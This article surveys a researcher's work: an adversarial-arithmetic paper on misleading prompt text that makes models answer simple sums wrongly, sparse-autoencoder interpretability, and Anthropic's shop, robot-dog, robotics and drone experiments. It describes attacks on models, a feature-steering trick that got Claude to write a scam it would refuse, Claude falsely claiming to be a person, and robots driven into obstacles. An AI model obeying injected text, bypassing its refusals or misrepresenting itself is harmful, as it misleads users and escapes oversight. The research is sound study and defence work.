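MATH no longer distinguishes between the leading models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model solved 97.3 percent of the same 500 problems with one answer per problem.

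### Talking models out of simple sums

Freeman's other paper from that autumn, *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, came out in November 2023 with him as the first of 30 authors. Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, and it is hard to test because people disagree about what good behaviour is. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by testing whether a model can add two small numbers correctly when someone inserts misleading text into the question. Nobody disputes that a model should get this right, and anyone can check the answer. But the misleading text can be anything, so the defender can't list every attack in advance.

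The researchers had one language model write misleading passages and kept those that made a second model answer wrongly. The passages were readable English, unlike the strings of odd characters that some other automated attacks produce. Every model they tested made mistakes, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Attacks the researchers wrote by hand worked on untrained versions of PaLM 2 with "extremely high probability". Larger models did not appear more resistant. Making a model give a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the most effective attacks, and the Claude models were the most resistant.

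The team made a small PaLM 2 model much more resistant to the attacks by training it further, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Before this training, very few repetitions of a false statement in the prompt made the model answer incorrectly, but afterwards it took thousands. The trained model also resisted most of the hand-written attacks, which were not used in training. One type still worked, and changing a few characters at the end of a prompt could bring back a failure that training had removed. Increasing the number of training examples from 500 to 30,000 made little difference.

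After about 1,000 steps, the training had also made the model much worse at copying short strings from its prompt, which it had done almost perfectly before. Its scores on two unrelated reasoning and guessing tasks dropped considerably, but its ability to solve arithmetic word problems did not change.

A second defence, which needed no training, had a larger PaLM 2 model review each answer against six written rules, including one to rely on its own knowledge over a contradictory detail in the question. This brought the model without extra training almost to the level of the trained one, though part of the improvement may come from a stronger model redoing the sum. The review made results worse for a model that already had the extra training.

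Later models do better on tests of this kind. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested the company's o1 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on two-digit sums and products and on MATH problems. The models generally resisted attacks better when they used more computation, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. They had an easier task than the models of 2023, because their prompts marked the untrusted passage and included an instruction to ignore it. The weakness has not gone away entirely, according to *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (November 2025).

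## Anthropic since late 2023: interpretability, office experiments and robots

Freeman joined Anthropic in November 2023, the month his arithmetic paper came out. The only source for that date is his profile on The Org, which lists him as a member of technical staff, a title Anthropic gives to both researchers and engineers.

In June and July 2026, Freeman co-wrote two posts about robots on the blog of the Frontier Red Team, which is part of Anthropic's policy organization. In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes the team's focus for 2026 as the safety of self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems, especially those that can act on the physical world. CBS News identifies Logan Graham as the team's head. Freeman is probably a member of the team, but the bylines don't prove it, because neither post gives his title and Anthropic says the blog occasionally carries work by other groups.

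### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Freeman was the nineteenth of 26 authors on one of Anthropic's best-known papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He was not one of its two core contributors.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took apart the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. As Claude reads, each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning, probably because the network stores more concepts than it has numbers, each as a pattern spread over many of them. The team trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list x as a sum of such patterns:

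x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature. Each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. Training penalized reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learned to describe each list with only a few features.

The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at a time on average. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers forced the feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a scam that it would normally have refused to write. The decomposition was far from complete, and about 65 percent of the 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million word fragments. The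 researchers also caution that a model can represent the concept of lying, and so have a feature for it, without telling lies.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how features in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, influence one another as the model produces an answer. The same month, a Google DeepMind team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that simpler detectors were better at spotting harmful requests. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

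### Claude as shopkeeper

In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and staff of the AI safety company Andon Labs restocked it. Anthropic's posts don't establish what part, if any, Freeman had in the project. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most effective changes was to make Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff could still talk it into bad decisions. It was ready to fix the price of a large onion order months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US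 law bans such contracts.

### Project Fetch: two teams and a robot dog

The shop depended on people for all physical work. The Frontier Red Team used a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, for its next experiment. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, which took place in a warehouse in August 2025. The post lists no authors.

Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, had one day to make the robot fetch a beach ball. The organizers assigned four of them at random to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that could not. The day had three stages:

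1. Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's handheld controller, to get used to the robot.
2. Connect a computer to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball and back.
3. Write a program that finds and fetches the ball with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, which was surprisingly hard because there were several ways to do it and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that advice, discarded the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organizers eventually gave them a hint, so their recorded time probably understates how long they would have needed alone. That team got the lidar working only near the end of the day.

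Once connected, the other team was faster than the Claude team at writing the steering program and tracking the robot's position. Its steering program was harder to use, because it showed occasional still images, while the Claude team's streamed video. The Claude team had an almost correct solution for position tracking in about the same time, but the coordinates were flipped. It switched to another member's approach, which failed, and later returned to fix the first one. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects such as steering the robot with typed commands in plain English.

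The Claude team also sent its robot forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer grabbed the robot before it reached the table.

Neither team finished the last task. The Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

Anthropic says the experiment was limited by its tiny sample, its single-day length and the participants' daily use of Claude at work. People new to AI would have needed time to learn how to use it, and those working without it would have been less disoriented than employees who had suddenly lost a familiar tool. The difference between two teams of novices would probably have been smaller.

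### The rerun without a human team

Before the August experiment, the organizers had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. The following June, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second attempt, with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task, and Opus 4.7 did the rest. The researchers left out the tasks that needed a person at the controls and ran the others three times.

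| | Four tasks both teams finished | The same four plus detecting the ball | Lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 min | not finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 min | 264 min | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and 19 times as fast as the team that had it. Much of its code worked on the first try. But it chose an outdated algorithm for detecting the ball, which probably explains why one of the three detection runs took much longer than the others.

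Those ratios are less exact than they look. Each human time comes from one team on one day, and another team of four might have found the right connection method within minutes. Repeating the model's run three times shows how much Opus 4.7 varies, but not how much human teams do. The participants were also beginners, and an experienced roboticist would presumably have been faster. The rerun didn't include a human team working with Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether human help would still have improved the result. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large, particularly as Opus 4.1 hadn't managed the first step.

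Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the starting point, but then pushed the ball with poor control. Whoever is steering has to see where the ball went after each nudge, work out what was wrong with the last command and adjust the next one. The human participants could do this with the handheld controller after some practice, but not with a program they had written. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and better supporting software, though they had not yet demonstrated it.

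Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics, and the authors attribute the progress to general scaling. This is plausible because most of what Opus 4.7 did quickly was software work, such as reading sensors and adapting existing code. None of the tasks required it to create a policy for moving the robot's legs.

### Claude plays robotics

The July post, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), also tested that lower level of control, using twelve language models from five companies. Freeman was the last of its four authors. The simplest tests were balancing a pendulum, controlling a one-legged hopper and playing a pinball-like game that the team invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The others used the 12-joint Go2, a 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid and a seven-joint robot arm. Nearly all the tests ran in the MuJoCo simulator,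 with some trials on a real Go2.

A model could control a body in up to four ways:

- **Direct control:** it chose each force, torque or small movement itself, one step at a time.
- **Programmatic control:** it wrote a Python program that chose the actions.
- **Policy control:** it gave high-level commands, such as a walking speed, to a policy that someone had already trained.
- **Reinforcement learning:** it designed the reward and the network, trained a policy from scratch and then used it.

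For the last of these, the models trained policies on many simulated copies of a robot on a GPU, much as Brax does.

The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested. The score is a normalized average over all the bodies and tasks except navigation with a trained walking policy. Some tasks give credit for partial progress, so 0.389 doesn't mean Mythos Preview completed 39 percent of them. Most settings had only 35 trials per model, which is enough to show broad trends but not to rank models with similar scores.

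#### Why the simulator had to wait

Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. A language model that doesn't reason first produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, and the robot would fall before the second command arrived. So the researchers paused the simulator while the model chose each action, which let them measure whether it could work out the right action regardless of how long it took. The direct-control scores for legged robots are therefore an upper bound, which a real robot could approach only if models became 200 to 400 times faster. The team also paused the simulator for programmatic control, but the delay matters less there because a finished program can run without waiting for the model.

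Legged robots were difficult even with the pause. The best Claude models kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the authors consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. But no model got the humanoid up from the floor in any trial. When the Go2 could start lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

#### The robot arm

The simulator kept running while the arm waited for commands, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over. This makes the results closer to what a real arm would do. The 40 tasks took place in a simulated kitchen and included putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the models received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the positions of the objects. They completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of attempts, with Mythos Preview the highest at 11 of 200.

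Newer models got further before failing. The researchers also added a cursor that the model could move over the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects had almost no effect, so the models seem to have lacked precise locations more than visual detail.

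The team also paired the models with MolmoAct, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, edit or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. Every model did far better this way than under direct control, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's performance than some older Claude models did because it overrode good proposals too often. The language models were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone. Several had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion, though each model had only 36 attempts.

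#### On a real floor

On the physical Go2, the models steered through a trained walking policy. In one test, they had to find an overturned table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet behind the robot, and walk up to it. Many stopped too far away. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, headed for the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, assessed it as safely to the left of the crosshair on its camera image, and walked straight into it. The robot caught a leg on the can and dragged it for a couple of metres.

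No model completed a loop of the office corridors, whatever help the team gave it. Models missed turns, or tried to make a second turn because they wrongly believed they had finished the first. In simulation, a compass reading improved navigation in every configuration tested, which fits the paper's explanation that the models mainly lose track of where they are.

### Physical access and risk

Freeman co-wrote two posts on robotics, and only the July one discusses risk. Neither separates his views from those of his co-authors. Berman and colleagues argue that what a model can do physically depends heavily on what it is connected to, so testing it in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot system. The cursor result supports this well, but the MolmoAct result supports it less directly, because on familiar tasks the pretrained policy supplied the skill and the language model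 interfered with it. The researchers want evaluations and deployments to treat the level of access as a core part of the system, and they call for ways to let a model affect certain objects but not others. They already consider it plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm in laboratories and light manufacturing, and they warn that misaligned behaviour with legged robots could cause serious physical harm.

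In the June post, which is about the pace of progress, Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence they have also seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work themselves. In Project Fetch, connecting to the robot and detecting the ball went through that sequence in under a year, but fetching the ball did not. They expect models to use off-the-shelf physical tools fairly easily before long, at least for limited purposes. They are less sure about models writing their own control policies or designing robots. They think there may be substantial barriers, but that it would be unwise to rule out rapid progress.

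In the 2025 post, Anthropic also argues that if models come close to automating the development of their successors, their ability to use robots and other hardware could improve abruptly, and that developers should therefore monitor this ability.

*Project Pilot*, a later study by Anthropic and Andon Labs that names no individual authors, tested whether models could carry out surveillance by making a drone find and follow a person in an office. For comparison, Andon Labs wrote its own reference software with help from coding agents. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 matched the reference software on four of five subtasks in its best runs and on three on average. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did, but it couldn't get from room to room because it had misjudged the layout and mistook a wall for a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that once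 models become reliable at such work, there will be pressure to treat human oversight as a cost instead of a safeguard.
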